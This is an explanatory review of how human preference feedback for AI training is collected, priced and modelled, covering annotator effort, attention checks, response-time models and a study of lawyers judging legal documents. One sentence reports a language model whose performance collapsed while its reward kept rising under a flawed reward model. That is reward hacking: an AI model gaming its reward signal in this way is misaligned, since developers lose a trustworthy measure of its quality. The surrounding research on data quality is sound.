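# Studying the people who give feedback for AI training: effort, interfaces, cost and data quality

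## How people give feedback to AI models, and what makes it costly

Human feedback, in machine learning, is any judgement, correction or example that a person supplies for a model to learn from. Developers use it for tasks such as choosing the better of two poems, where they cannot write a program that recognises a good output as they can for arithmetic or some code. The people who supply the feedback are called annotators. Many are crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit through online platforms for short paid tasks.

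Annotators usually give feedback through pairwise comparison, in which they see two outputs and pick the better one. These choices are called preference data, and training a model to produce outputs that people's recorded judgements favour is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, the main reason for asking people to choose is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The same holds outside text, for example when the two outputs are short clips of a robot's or game-playing agent's behaviour, called trajectory segments.

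### One label from start to finish

Few developers publish both their preference data and the way they collected it. The chip company NVIDIA is an exception. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how its researchers gathered about 40,000 comparisons. They took prompts that real users had typed into chatbots and had two different models from a pool of 17 answer each one. The annotator reads the conversation so far (about 2,600 characters on average) and two answers of about 1,700 characters each. The annotator then chooses among six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and writes a sentence or two to justify the choice. Ties are not allowed, but the annotator can declare both answers invalid. Annotators may search the internet to check facts, but they may not consult a language model.

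For every item, three to five annotators independently rate which of two responses is better. The researchers drop the item if any annotator called both responses invalid. Otherwise, they take the three ratings that are closest together and average them, or drop the item if even those three are far apart. Suppose five annotators answer −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first response. The closest three ratings are 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67, rounded to 2. The dataset therefore records the second response as better and leaves out the ratings of the two people who preferred the first.

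The surviving choices train a reward model, a model that scores outputs as annotators would. Wang and colleagues built theirs from an existing language model plus a layer that turns its internal representation of an answer into a single number. The link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, then

P(A chosen over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

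If A's score is a = 2 and B's is b = 1, the probability that an annotator picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. A gap of 3 between the scores gives 0.95, and a gap of zero gives 0.5. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change it.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices more probable. In the standard version, the size of the adjustment is one minus the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73, the adjustment is 0.27 when the annotator picks A and 0.73, in the opposite direction, when the annotator picks B. The larger adjustment is desirable if the annotator noticed something the scores did not reflect, but harmful if the annotator was not reading.

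Developers then use the reward model to train the language model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes several answers, the reward model predicts the probability that answer A would beat answer B, and the training program subtracts one half from that probability. In the example above the result is +0.23, so the program makes A more likely; with the pair in reverse order it is −0.23, so the program makes B less likely. A second term keeps the language model close to a running average of its earlier versions. Developers can also train without a reward model. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) used direct preference optimisation, in which the program raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one directly from the recorded choices.

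### Other forms of feedback

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, shows that people can give a model many kinds of feedback besides choosing between two outputs. In a rating, the annotator scores a single output, for instance with four stars or a thumbs up. In a ranking, the annotator puts several outputs in order. A rubric is a list of written criteria, each worth points, for scoring one output at a time. A correction changes what the model did, for instance by rewriting a faulty sentence or pushing a robot's arm to the right place. In a demonstration, a person does the whole task for the model to imitate. Free text is a comment in ordinary words, which another program has to translate into a training signal.

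Metz and colleagues expect comparisons of observed behaviour to be the most consistent of these, because the annotator has few ways to answer, and they expect demonstrations to vary most. Their argument is based on the structure of the task and doesn't address how much a model learns from each minute of a person's time.

### Stand-ins for annotators

A simulated teacher is a program that answers comparison questions using a known reward function, with or without added errors. In a video game, for example, it can look up the points earned in each clip and choose the clip with more. Researchers use simulated teachers because a method needs many trial runs before anyone can trust it. *CueLearner* (2025), a study of robot learning, used human feedback only for a final test on hardware, because the researchers considered human annotators impractical for the number of experiments and repeat runs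 required.

Asghari and colleagues built a counterpart for language models, an artificial annotator. A large reward model trained on real human choices scores two answers, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into a probability. A random draw then decides the choice. When the scores differ by 1, the annotator picks the lower-scoring answer 27% of the time. Its error rate depends only on this difference, so it does not rise after thousands of items or when answers are long.

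An LLM judge is a large language model that rates or compares outputs in place of a person, and preference data labelled by a model is called synthetic preference data. Its appeal is its low price. Banerjee and colleagues generated and labelled examples for one to two cents each, even though their judge voted 32 times on every pair, with the order of the answers shuffled. By contrast, *Metric Match* (2026) reports that labelling by an expert oncologist can cost up to $500 an hour, for tasks that can take several hours.

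### Time, workload and care

Researchers use "effort" to mean several things that can vary independently. Metz and colleagues divide the ease of giving feedback into cognitive load, which is the mental demand and exhaustion a person experiences, and temporal demand, which is the time the feedback takes. Researchers measure cognitive load through surveys or ratings. Care, meaning how attentively an annotator actually works, has to be measured separately.

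Researchers measure how long a judgement takes from the logs of the annotation software, and they have to decide how to handle breaks. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) counted from the moment an item opened to the final selection and excluded pauses longer than 30 seconds. The mean was about 57 seconds per judgement and the median about 48. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) instead excluded times far from the median, and a plain choice between two long answers to a difficult question took 419 seconds. There is therefore no standard duration for a judgement. The rule for cleaning the data also affects the result, because a pause filter may remove time that someone spent reading a long answer without touching the mouse.

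Researchers measure felt workload with questionnaires, most often the NASA-TLX. According to *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025), Hart and Staveland developed it in 1988 with six components: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, effort, performance and frustration. Critics warn that a single total can hide which component is responsible for the workload. In the version used in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), temporal demand is a feeling, measured with the question "How much time pressure did you feel", whereas Metz and colleagues use the same term for clock time.

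A task can feel less demanding even when people have the same amount of time to do it. In *Atlas* (2026), 14 people examined long records of AI agents' behaviour with an ordinary interface and with a new one, under the same time limit. Thirteen reported a lower workload with the new interface, and the median workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. Temporal demand, or how rushed people felt, was among the components that fell.

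How carefully people give feedback is the hardest thing to observe, so researchers add checks. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) used three with crowdworkers who compared pairs of work tasks. Before starting, workers answered eight practice pairs with an obvious answer and had to get at least seven right. One item in the main task contained an instruction to select a particular option. Five pairs appeared twice with the order swapped, and the researchers removed anyone who contradicted themselves on more than two.

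These checks differ a great deal in strength. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand option fails the swapped pairs every time, while one who clicks at random passes them half the time. Random clicking gets through the practice round only about once in 28 attempts. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) requires seven expected answers out of ten, which would admit about 17% of random clickers if each question had two options. Reporting that annotators passed the attention checks therefore means little unless the passing rule is also given. A long response time doesn't prove care either, since the annotator may have been confused or distracted. Researchers use drift-diffusion models, which treat a decision as evidence accumulating to a threshold, and economic models of incentives to try to explain how time, error and care are connected.

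### What counts as a good label

Quality can mean how well feedback matches a reference label. This definition works well when a right answer exists. There is no right answer to which of two poems is better, so researchers use an expert's choice or a majority vote as the reference, and "accuracy" then means agreement with those particular people.

Another meaning is agreement between annotators, usually with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

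kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a study by Banerjee and colleagues, two of the researchers each labelled 50 helpfulness comparisons and agreed on 80% of them. The reported kappa of 0.58 implies that they would have agreed on about 52% by chance. On summaries they agreed on 60%, for a kappa of 0.21. Agreement between annotators differs from self-consistency, which is how often one annotator repeats a label on the same item. The LLM judge that labelled the study's training data matched its own majority verdict in 92% of votes on helpfulness and 88% on summaries.

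Agreement also depends on whether researchers calculate it before or after removing disputed labels. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 (weighting counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones) after removing outlying labels and disputed items. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.268 and 0.389 for two other datasets that kept their dissenting labels. Better annotators may explain part of the difference, but keeping the three most similar answers out of five will raise kappa whoever the annotators are.

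Raters can agree closely with one another and still measure the wrong thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed 1,600 machine-written summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had scored. For coherence, the reliability of each panel's average score was high, at 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, where 1 is perfect, but the correlation between the two panels was only 0.04. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the article and hardly at all with the system that had summarised it. Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right. The experts had also rated in a second round, in which they could see their colleagues' scores, so the panels differed in procedure as well as expertise. Anyone who had hired only one panel would have seen good reliability and had no sign that the other would disagree. *Augmenting Human Evaluation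 with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a similar caution about machine judges, which may agree closely with people and still be rating something else.

Data quality can also mean the performance of the model trained on the data, since developers ultimately want a better model. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on labels for English prompts and another on labels for prompts in other languages. The multilingual one was more accurate on RM-Bench, a test of reward models (82.4% against 79.9%). Yet the language model trained with it scored 69.8 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, against 87.0 for the one trained with the English reward model. Two things weaken this comparison: the training prompts also differed, and the English reward model was ahead on a second accuracy test. *R-Align* (2026) reports a tighter comparison, in which two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy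 each supervised the same language model in the same set-up. The language model kept improving under one, but under the other its performance collapsed even as its reward rose.

Part of the explanation is that accuracy measures only which answer got the higher score, while training also uses the size of the gap. A reward model that always scored the right answer 0.01 higher would have perfect accuracy, but in Asghari and colleagues' scheme it would give a signal of 0.0025 instead of 0.23. Accuracy tests also use a fixed set of answers, and a language model in training soon starts to write different ones. Lambert describes reward-model accuracy as "a proxy for a proxy" in *Lecture 8*.

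### The price of a usable item

If annotators earn $16 an hour and need 90 seconds per comparison, one label costs 40 cents, and three annotators per item cost $1.20. If the buyer discards 10% of the labels, the cost rises to about $1.33 per usable item ($1.20 / 0.9), before platform fees and management. Banerjee and colleagues assume a similar $1.30 for annotators' labour, but they derived it by dividing an older project's total bill by its number of examples, so the similarity does not confirm this estimate.

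The result depends heavily on the assumptions. *MERIT Feedback* reports that its survey of 20 choices, expected to take ten minutes, took 26.1 on average. An overrun of the same proportion here would raise the price from $1.33 to $3.48 at constant hourly pay. If one bad label spoils the whole item, and bad labels fall at random, a 10% discard rate loses 27% of items and the price becomes $1.65. *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA's earlier dataset, used up to five annotators per sample and kept three, and at least two people reviewed every annotation. Five labels at 40 cents each cost $2.00, excluding the reviewers' pay.

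The cost of usable data depends partly on how researchers decide what is usable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) paid people to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments meant one person or several, which is a labelling task, not a preference task. Discarding 23 of 41 crowdworkers raised their cost from $40.98 to $93.33 per 100 examples, above the $68.75 for local students. But the rule was strict. It removed people who failed items that required looking up the context, and then the less accurate half of the rest. With nobody discarded, 100 correct labels cost $59.82 from crowdworkers and $85.13 from students.

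Buying preference data on a commercial scale adds costs beyond the price per item. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks. Buyers should expect to discard more of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still working out what to ask for. They also need a working training system ready to test each delivery. Lambert writes that many new teams skip human data for these reasons and use feedback from AI models instead.

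## Theories of effort, time and error in human labels

To judge the price of a label, a buyer needs to know roughly how often annotators pick the worse answer, and why. The simplest model treats their mistakes as random noise. Drift-diffusion models, which come from psychology, predict response times as well as errors. Principal-agent models, which come from economics, assume that being careful takes effort and that the employer has to pay annotators for it.

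### The noisy chooser

In the noisy-chooser model, an annotator prefers the better answer but sometimes slips. A single number, the rationality parameter beta (β), sets how often, by multiplying the gap between the two answers' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

At β = 0 the gap has no effect, and the annotator chooses at random, even between a correct answer and gibberish. At β = 1 the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When the gap is 1, the annotator picks the better answer 62% of the time at β = 0.5 and 95% at β = 3. As β increases, the error rate approaches zero, however small the gap. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a β between 0 and 1 to measure how committed an annotator is to the job.

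Mistakes of this kind are most common when the two answers are nearly equally good, which is when picking the worse one does the least harm. They also cancel out in a large enough group, where most people will pick the better answer as long as β is above zero.

A single β, like the artificial annotator of Asghari and colleagues, does not account for fatigue or skimming. It also leaves out bias. Suppose the shorter of two answers is better by 1, but annotators favour the longer one by 1.5 on the same scale because of its length. With β = 1, they will pick the better answer only 38% of the time. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of that rate more precise but does not correct the bias.

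Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the single β with a separate level of attention for each comparison, and adds a term for bias:

log-odds of choosing A = bias + attention × gap

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B. The reasoning is that examining an answer takes mental effort, so annotators examine less where the effort is greater. A 50–50 split can then mean either that the answers are equally good or that one contains a serious error that nobody looked for because it takes ten minutes to find. A standard reward model gives the two answers almost the same score in either case. Xing is most concerned about fluent but subtly misleading answers, where the difference in quality is large but hard to notice.

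Labels alone cannot show which explanation is right. Suppose annotators choose A 62% of the time. If they paid full attention and had no bias, A is better by 0.5. If they paid half attention, A is better by 1. If they have a bias of 0.5 towards A, the two answers may be equally good. All three explanations fit the data equally well, and collecting more labels would not distinguish between them. Low attention also makes each label less informative. When attention is already low, halving it requires about four times as many labels to be equally sure which answer is better.

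Uneven attention can put the wrong answer first even when most annotators prefer the better answer in every pair. Xing gives an example where A is the best answer, B is second and C is worst. In one version, annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, perhaps because C's faults are obvious next to B. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are then about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. A reward model trained on these choices would rank B first, because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

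Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. If one score per chatbot explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop (A against B, B against C, C against A) would add up to zero, apart from sampling noise. In 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots, 4.2% of the variation didn't fit any set of scores, compared with 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The single-score model is therefore wrong, but it loses only about 0.0013 bits of information per vote after correcting for noise. Uneven attention may not be the cause. As Xing acknowledges, the votes come from many people and cover many kinds of question, and pooling them can produce the same pattern.

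### Drift diffusion: what response times add

Xing suggests looking for evidence outside the labels, such as response times. The standard theory of how response times relate to choices is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person comparing two options, A and B, accumulates evidence over time. The running total starts at zero and varies randomly, but has a steady drift towards the option the person prefers. The person chooses A if the total reaches an upper boundary first and B if it reaches a lower boundary first. A stronger preference produces a larger drift, so the total reaches a boundary sooner and reaches the wrong one less often.

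The distance to the boundary represents caution, or how much evidence the person wants before deciding. As Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, someone with a lower boundary decides faster but less consistently.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the formulas. Here r is the drift and a is the boundary (not the score of an answer, as it was earlier):

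P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ar))

mean decision time = (a / r) × tanh(ar)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. When r = 0, the mean time is a². The formula for choices is the same as the noisy chooser's, with 2a in place of β, so in this model a more cautious person is also more rational. The results below are for a boundary of 1. Time is in the model's own units, not seconds, and the average choice counts each A as +1 and each B as −1.

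| Drift | Probability of choosing A | Mean time | Average choice | Average choice ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 2 |

The last column matches the first. In general, dividing the average choice by the mean time gives r/a, so a researcher who knows the boundary can work out how strong the preference is. Choices alone are a poor measure of strong preferences, because almost every choice is the same. If the drift rises from 2 to 3, the probability of choosing A goes from 98.2% to 99.8%, which would take hundreds of labels to detect, while the mean time falls by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33. For weak preferences, Li, Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that response times added little but did no harm.

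The calculation needs averages, but most preference datasets have only a few labels per item. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) avoids this problem in theory by assuming several annotators with exactly the same preferences. Sawarni and colleagues instead predict the mean time for each comparison from its features, and design the training so that modest prediction errors barely affect the result.

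Annotators' preferences usually differ, so choices alone can favour the wrong option. Suppose 40% of annotators prefer A with a drift of 2, and 60% prefer B with a drift of 1, all with a boundary of 1. Only 46% of the choices go to A, yet the average preference favours A by 0.2 (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1). In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that choices and response times together are enough to recover this average, even if every annotator is anonymous and answers only once. Their formula gives very fast choices a large weight and very slow ones almost none.

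These methods work on some real human data. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) used data from an experiment in which people chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They fitted a model to 100 choices per person and predicted another 40 with an average error of 6%, lower than that of a model trained on choices alone. The 2026 study pooled the same data as if the participants were anonymous. Its estimate of the average preference had a similarity of 0.998 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 without response times. The improvement is small, and the task is much simpler than most annotation because two sums of money and a date take only a moment to read.

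*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) applies response times to preference data for language models. It assumes only that, for any one annotator, a faster choice means a stronger preference, so it doesn't need the drift-diffusion formulas. The method sorts each annotator's comparisons by response time and trains the reward model to put larger gaps between the two answers' scores when the choice was faster. With simulated response times, it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. But the researchers generated those times so that stronger preferences were faster, so the result shows only that the method can use the signal when it exists.

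The method failed with real response times. Kaufmann and colleagues report that response time was not a useful signal of preference strength in MultiPref, a set of comparisons of chatbot answers by 227 crowdworkers. Information about strength was still useful, because the same method raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points when they measured strength by how much the four annotators of each item agreed.

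Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the timings were contaminated because the annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge separate categories and write justifications. That is plausible, but they had no cleaner timings to test it on. Reading may also explain the failure. Drift-diffusion models usually treat the time a person needs to take in the options as a constant, which makes sense for pictures of snacks but not for pages of text. The researchers compared times only between items of similar length, so length alone is unlikely to explain the failure, but texts of the same length can still differ a lot in difficulty.

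The basic model also implies that, for any given comparison, wrong choices take as long on average as right ones, but Echenique, Fallah and Jordan note that errors are often faster in some experiments with difficult tasks. Psychologists account for this by letting the evidence start at a random point instead of zero, so that a person who starts out leaning the wrong way can reach the wrong boundary quickly.

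### Paying for care that the employer cannot see

Principal-agent models treat an annotator's level of care as a decision, whereas the noisy-chooser and drift-diffusion models take it as given. A company (the principal) hires an annotator (the agent) whose effort it cannot observe. Careful work is tiring, and a careless label earns the same pay unless the company checks it. Since the company can afford to check only a sample, it has to decide which labels to check and how to link pay to the results.

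Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model carelessness as coin-flipping. An annotator with a commitment of 0.8 judges 80% of items properly and flips a coin for the rest, and so gets 10% of even the most obvious comparisons wrong. A noisy chooser with a low β, by contrast, rarely gets an obvious comparison wrong.

The usual way to check an annotator's work is to have an expert label some of the same items, but this works badly when tastes differ. Suppose people split 60–40 on a typical comparison, and both the annotator and the expert follow that split. A careful annotator will then agree with the expert only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one who flips coins will agree 50% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how divided people would be on the items in four real datasets. For three of the four, they calculated that even an ideal test would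 need 100 to 500 checked items per annotator to be reasonably reliable. If an annotator labels 1,000 items a week, a company that can afford that much expert checking might as well pay the experts to do the labelling.

Their alternative is self-consistency monitoring, in which the annotator labels a random subset of items twice without any expert. The expected result is

share of matching labels = (1 + (1 − δ) × commitment) / 2

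where δ (delta) allows for careful people who change their minds. With δ = 0.1, a fully careful annotator gives matching labels 95% of the time, an annotator with a commitment of 0.8 does so 86% of the time, and a coin-flipper 50%. These are much easier to tell apart than 52% and 50%, and the annotator's taste no longer matters.

Self-consistency monitoring misses some kinds of carelessness, though. Someone who always picks the longer answer is consistent, and someone who remembers the first label can repeat it. The formula also leaves out lapses on the second showing. If attention lapsed independently each time, the annotator with a commitment of 0.8 would match 79% of the time, not 86%, and a company using the formula would underestimate that person's commitment.

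Once the company has a consistency score, it can pay a bonus to everyone above a threshold. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare this scheme with an ideal one in which the company can see effort directly. With n checked items, the company's loss relative to the ideal is of order 1/√(n log n). This is slow compared with ordinary quality testing, where the thing being tested doesn't react and the chance of a wrong verdict can shrink exponentially as n grows. An annotator who was almost certain to pass could save some effort and still almost certainly get the bonus, so a sensible annotator eases off until passing is less certain. Luck then partly determines who gets paid, and annotators who dislike risk want extra money to accept it.

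Going from 25 checks to 100 cuts the company's loss by a factor of about 2.4. If pay instead rises in proportion to the share of checks passed, the loss is of order 1/n, and the same increase cuts it by a factor of 4. These rates hold for large n and assume that annotators dislike risk, understand the payment rule and work out their best response to it. If annotators care only about their average pay, proportional pay can match the ideal however few items the company checks.

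A company can also check annotators with golden questions, which are items with known answers hidden among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues show that the 1/√(n log n) rate applies to bonuses based on a broad class of such tests. They say the questions should have certain answers, because a wrong answer to a question that divides careful people doesn't show that an annotator was careless. The questions should also look like the rest of the work, because otherwise annotators can spot them and be careful only there. To find suitable items, the researchers select the comparisons for which a reward model's confidence is highest, and they suggest that experts then filter the list.

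They tested this with 90 annotators on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants. Each annotator chose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons, including two golden questions, and earned a bonus of half the base pay for getting both of those right. For 45 of the annotators the golden questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response. Accuracy on the seven ordinary comparisons was:

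| Type of golden question | Annotators who passed | Annotators who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the other items | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated good annotators from bad ones by 11 points, and the instructions separated them by 7. With 45 people per group and seven comparisons each, that four-point difference could easily be chance. The experiment compares people who passed with people who failed, so it tests whether golden questions can identify careful annotators. It doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, since everyone was offered one.

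Two golden questions are also too few to judge an individual. An annotator who answers by flipping a coin passes both 25% of the time, and one with a commitment of 0.8 does so 81% of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few tens of questions, up to about a hundred. But golden questions need answers that are certain, so they tend to be easy. An annotator could pass all of them and still miss the well-hidden errors that worry Xing.

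### Telling a clear preference from a careless click

Methods based on drift diffusion treat a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference, but an employer paying for careful work may suspect that the annotator didn't read the question. The drift-diffusion model allows for both explanations, because people also choose faster when the boundary, the amount of evidence they need before choosing, is lower.

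If a preference has a drift of 1, an annotator with a boundary of 1 needs 0.76 units of time on average and picks the preferred answer 88% of the time. An annotator who stops at half as much evidence needs only 0.23 units and picks it 73% of the time. The average choice divided by the mean time is 1 for the first annotator and 2 for the second. A researcher who assumes that everyone has a boundary of 1 will therefore conclude that the hastier annotator's preference is twice as strong, although it is the same preference and the label is less accurate. The formula of Echenique, Fallah and colleagues is vulnerable to the same error because it gives the fastest choices the most weight and assumes one boundary for everybody. They acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators or over time.

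ResponseRank compares response times only within each annotator, which corrects for people who are always quick or always slow. This doesn't help when the same person is careful in the morning and careless by the end of the day.

Repeating items with the order of the answers swapped would help more. Two annotators might both take 0.48 units of time on average, one with a strong preference (a drift of 2) and a boundary of 1, the other with hardly any preference (a drift of 0.2) and a boundary of 0.7. A single choice and response time from each would not be enough to tell them apart. If each judged the item again independently, the first would repeat the original choice 96% of the time and the second 51%. Repeats won't expose someone who always picks the longer answer, but golden questions will if the longer answer is clearly worse in some of them.

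Timings are more useful if the software records reading time and deciding time separately. Nobody can read two 1,700-character answers and form a considered preference within five seconds. It also helps to compare an annotator's times across items, because a careful annotator should slow down on comparisons that divide other annotators, while someone who is skimming may be equally fast on all of them.

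The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment that changes how careful annotators are without changing what they prefer. Researchers could randomly choose some annotators and offer them a larger bonus for passing hidden checks, or make them wait before answering. The extra care should change few of the fast answers if they reflected clear preferences, but many if they came from skimming.

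## Experiments that change the question annotators are asked

An employer who cannot see how carefully annotators work can still choose what to ask them. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this choice matters by asking two kinds of question of 51 lawyers in the United States with a median of ten years' experience. The lawyers judged documents that a language model had written for 30 tasks, such as revising a contract clause in a client's favour. They scored each document against a rubric prepared by legal experts on some tasks, and picked the better of two documents on others.

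### Rubrics and comparisons in legal work

The researchers needed to know which document was better without relying on either method, so they prompted the model to write each one at an excellent, good or intermediate level. The prompt set six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness, to the same level. Real documents are usually more mixed, for instance thorough but unclear.

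Each task took three judgements under either method, because a lawyer can score three documents one by one or compare them in three pairs. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |
| Single judgements that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, all lawyers pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |

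For rubrics, a match in the second row means the document from the higher level got the higher score, and a tie counts as half a match. The third row combines all the lawyers' judgements on a task before checking the order. A correlation of 1 means the judgements gave exactly the intended order, and 0 means they had no relation to it.

Pooling explains why the gap is so much wider in the third row. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently has a 67% chance of picking the better document, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. The real results were close to this, with pooled comparisons ranking good above intermediate on 93% of tasks and excellent above good on 83%. Pooled rubric scores gave the correct order on only 60% and 53% of tasks, where guessing would give 50%.

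The rubrics seem to have missed most of the differences between documents from different levels. When Yang and colleagues compared documents from two levels one criterion at a time, both received the same points about three-quarters of the time. Hiring more lawyers would not help with that, but a different rubric might, so the result may not apply to other rubrics.

A developer can also see from a rubric score which criteria a document failed, a benefit these figures don't measure. A comparison records only which document the lawyer preferred, which is little help to someone who wants to fix the weaker one or check the verdict.

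### How much of the advantage comes from length

In 99.3% of the pairs, the document from the higher level was longer. Someone who always picked the longer document would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did.

Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept each excellent document and generated a new version of the weaker one that was longer. The excellent document had won 70.3% of these comparisons the first time, and now it won 43.7%. To estimate the part that length played, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it:

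share before = 50% + Q + L

share after = 50% + Q − L

Here L is the contribution of length and Q is that of everything else. Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0. Length is therefore associated with about two-thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. This estimate is rough, because other differences could plausibly make up anywhere from 6% to 57% of the advantage.

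This model predicts that lawyers would pick the excellent document 57% of the time if both documents were equally long, slightly above the 54% for rubric scores. But the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and nobody tested whether length also raised the rubric figure, as it may have.

This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. A longer legal document may cover more exceptions, and a model that has to stretch a weak answer may add useful material along with the padding. But length may also help explain how quickly the lawyers worked. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 480 words in 1.92 minutes, while in half the pairs the documents differed in length by roughly 600 words or more. Each document appeared in two of a lawyer's three pairs, so the second reading could be quicker, but many of the lawyers probably still skimmed.

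### Senior lawyers and LLM judges

Comparisons matched the intended order more often than rubric scores did at every level of experience, but the most senior lawyers were close to chance with both methods.

| Years of experience | Lawyers | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4–7 | 14 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8–11 | 15 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12–15 | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
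| 16–19 | 3 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% | 50.6% |

Senior lawyers may give less credit for length, or they may disagree with a language model about what makes legal work excellent. The study's results don't show which explanation is right, and several of the groups are tiny.

Yang and colleagues also gave both kinds of question to eight LLM judges, and all eight did better with comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the intended order in 60% of comparisons and 43% of rubric pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached 89% with comparisons, well above the lawyers' score, but 47% with rubrics. The 89% is hard to interpret because a preference for longer answers would also produce it, and because an earlier Claude model had written the documents.

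Penalties caused much of GPT-5.4's trouble with rubrics. It gave the better documents more points but also deducted more, perhaps because a longer document contains more to object to. Without the penalties, its pooled scores ranked excellent documents above intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Removing the penalties made little difference for the lawyers.

### When a comparison saves time

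Scoring took longer than choosing in the legal study, as expected when some rubrics had more than 20 criteria. A single overall rating is much less work, but it also took longer than a comparison in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026). Seven people rated ten paintings from 1 to 10 and made ten comparisons, and the researchers kept the five whose answers varied enough to suggest they were paying attention. A rating took 27.3 seconds on average, and a comparison took 10.7.

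Comparisons save proportionally less time on a whole dataset than on a single judgement, because a developer usually learns less from one comparison than from one rating. Bethi and colleagues estimate that collecting five ratings for each of 1,000 paintings would take 38 hours, while five comparisons for each would take 15. But their models for predicting taste did nearly as well with comparisons as with ratings only when the paintings showed recognisable scenes and each had about seven to ten comparisons. Collecting ten comparisons per painting would take 30 hours, which reduces the saving from 61% to 21%.

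Even that may overstate the case for comparisons. The researchers derived the training comparisons from existing ratings, so the data didn't include the mistakes people make when they compare paintings directly. In the timing experiment, participants agreed with one another less when they compared than when they rated. Only five people took part, making ten comparisons each, so this is weak evidence that comparing lowers agreement, but it gives no evidence that comparing raises it.

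For image captions, choosing between two saved little time over rating one. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight people judge how well captions described pictures. Rating one caption took 10.2 seconds on average, and choosing between two took 9.5 seconds, whether they described the same picture or different ones. Only four of the eight participants were faster at choosing between captions for the same picture than at rating. The researchers still count their prediction about speed as supported, partly because of the painting study, but their own timings don't show a significant difference.

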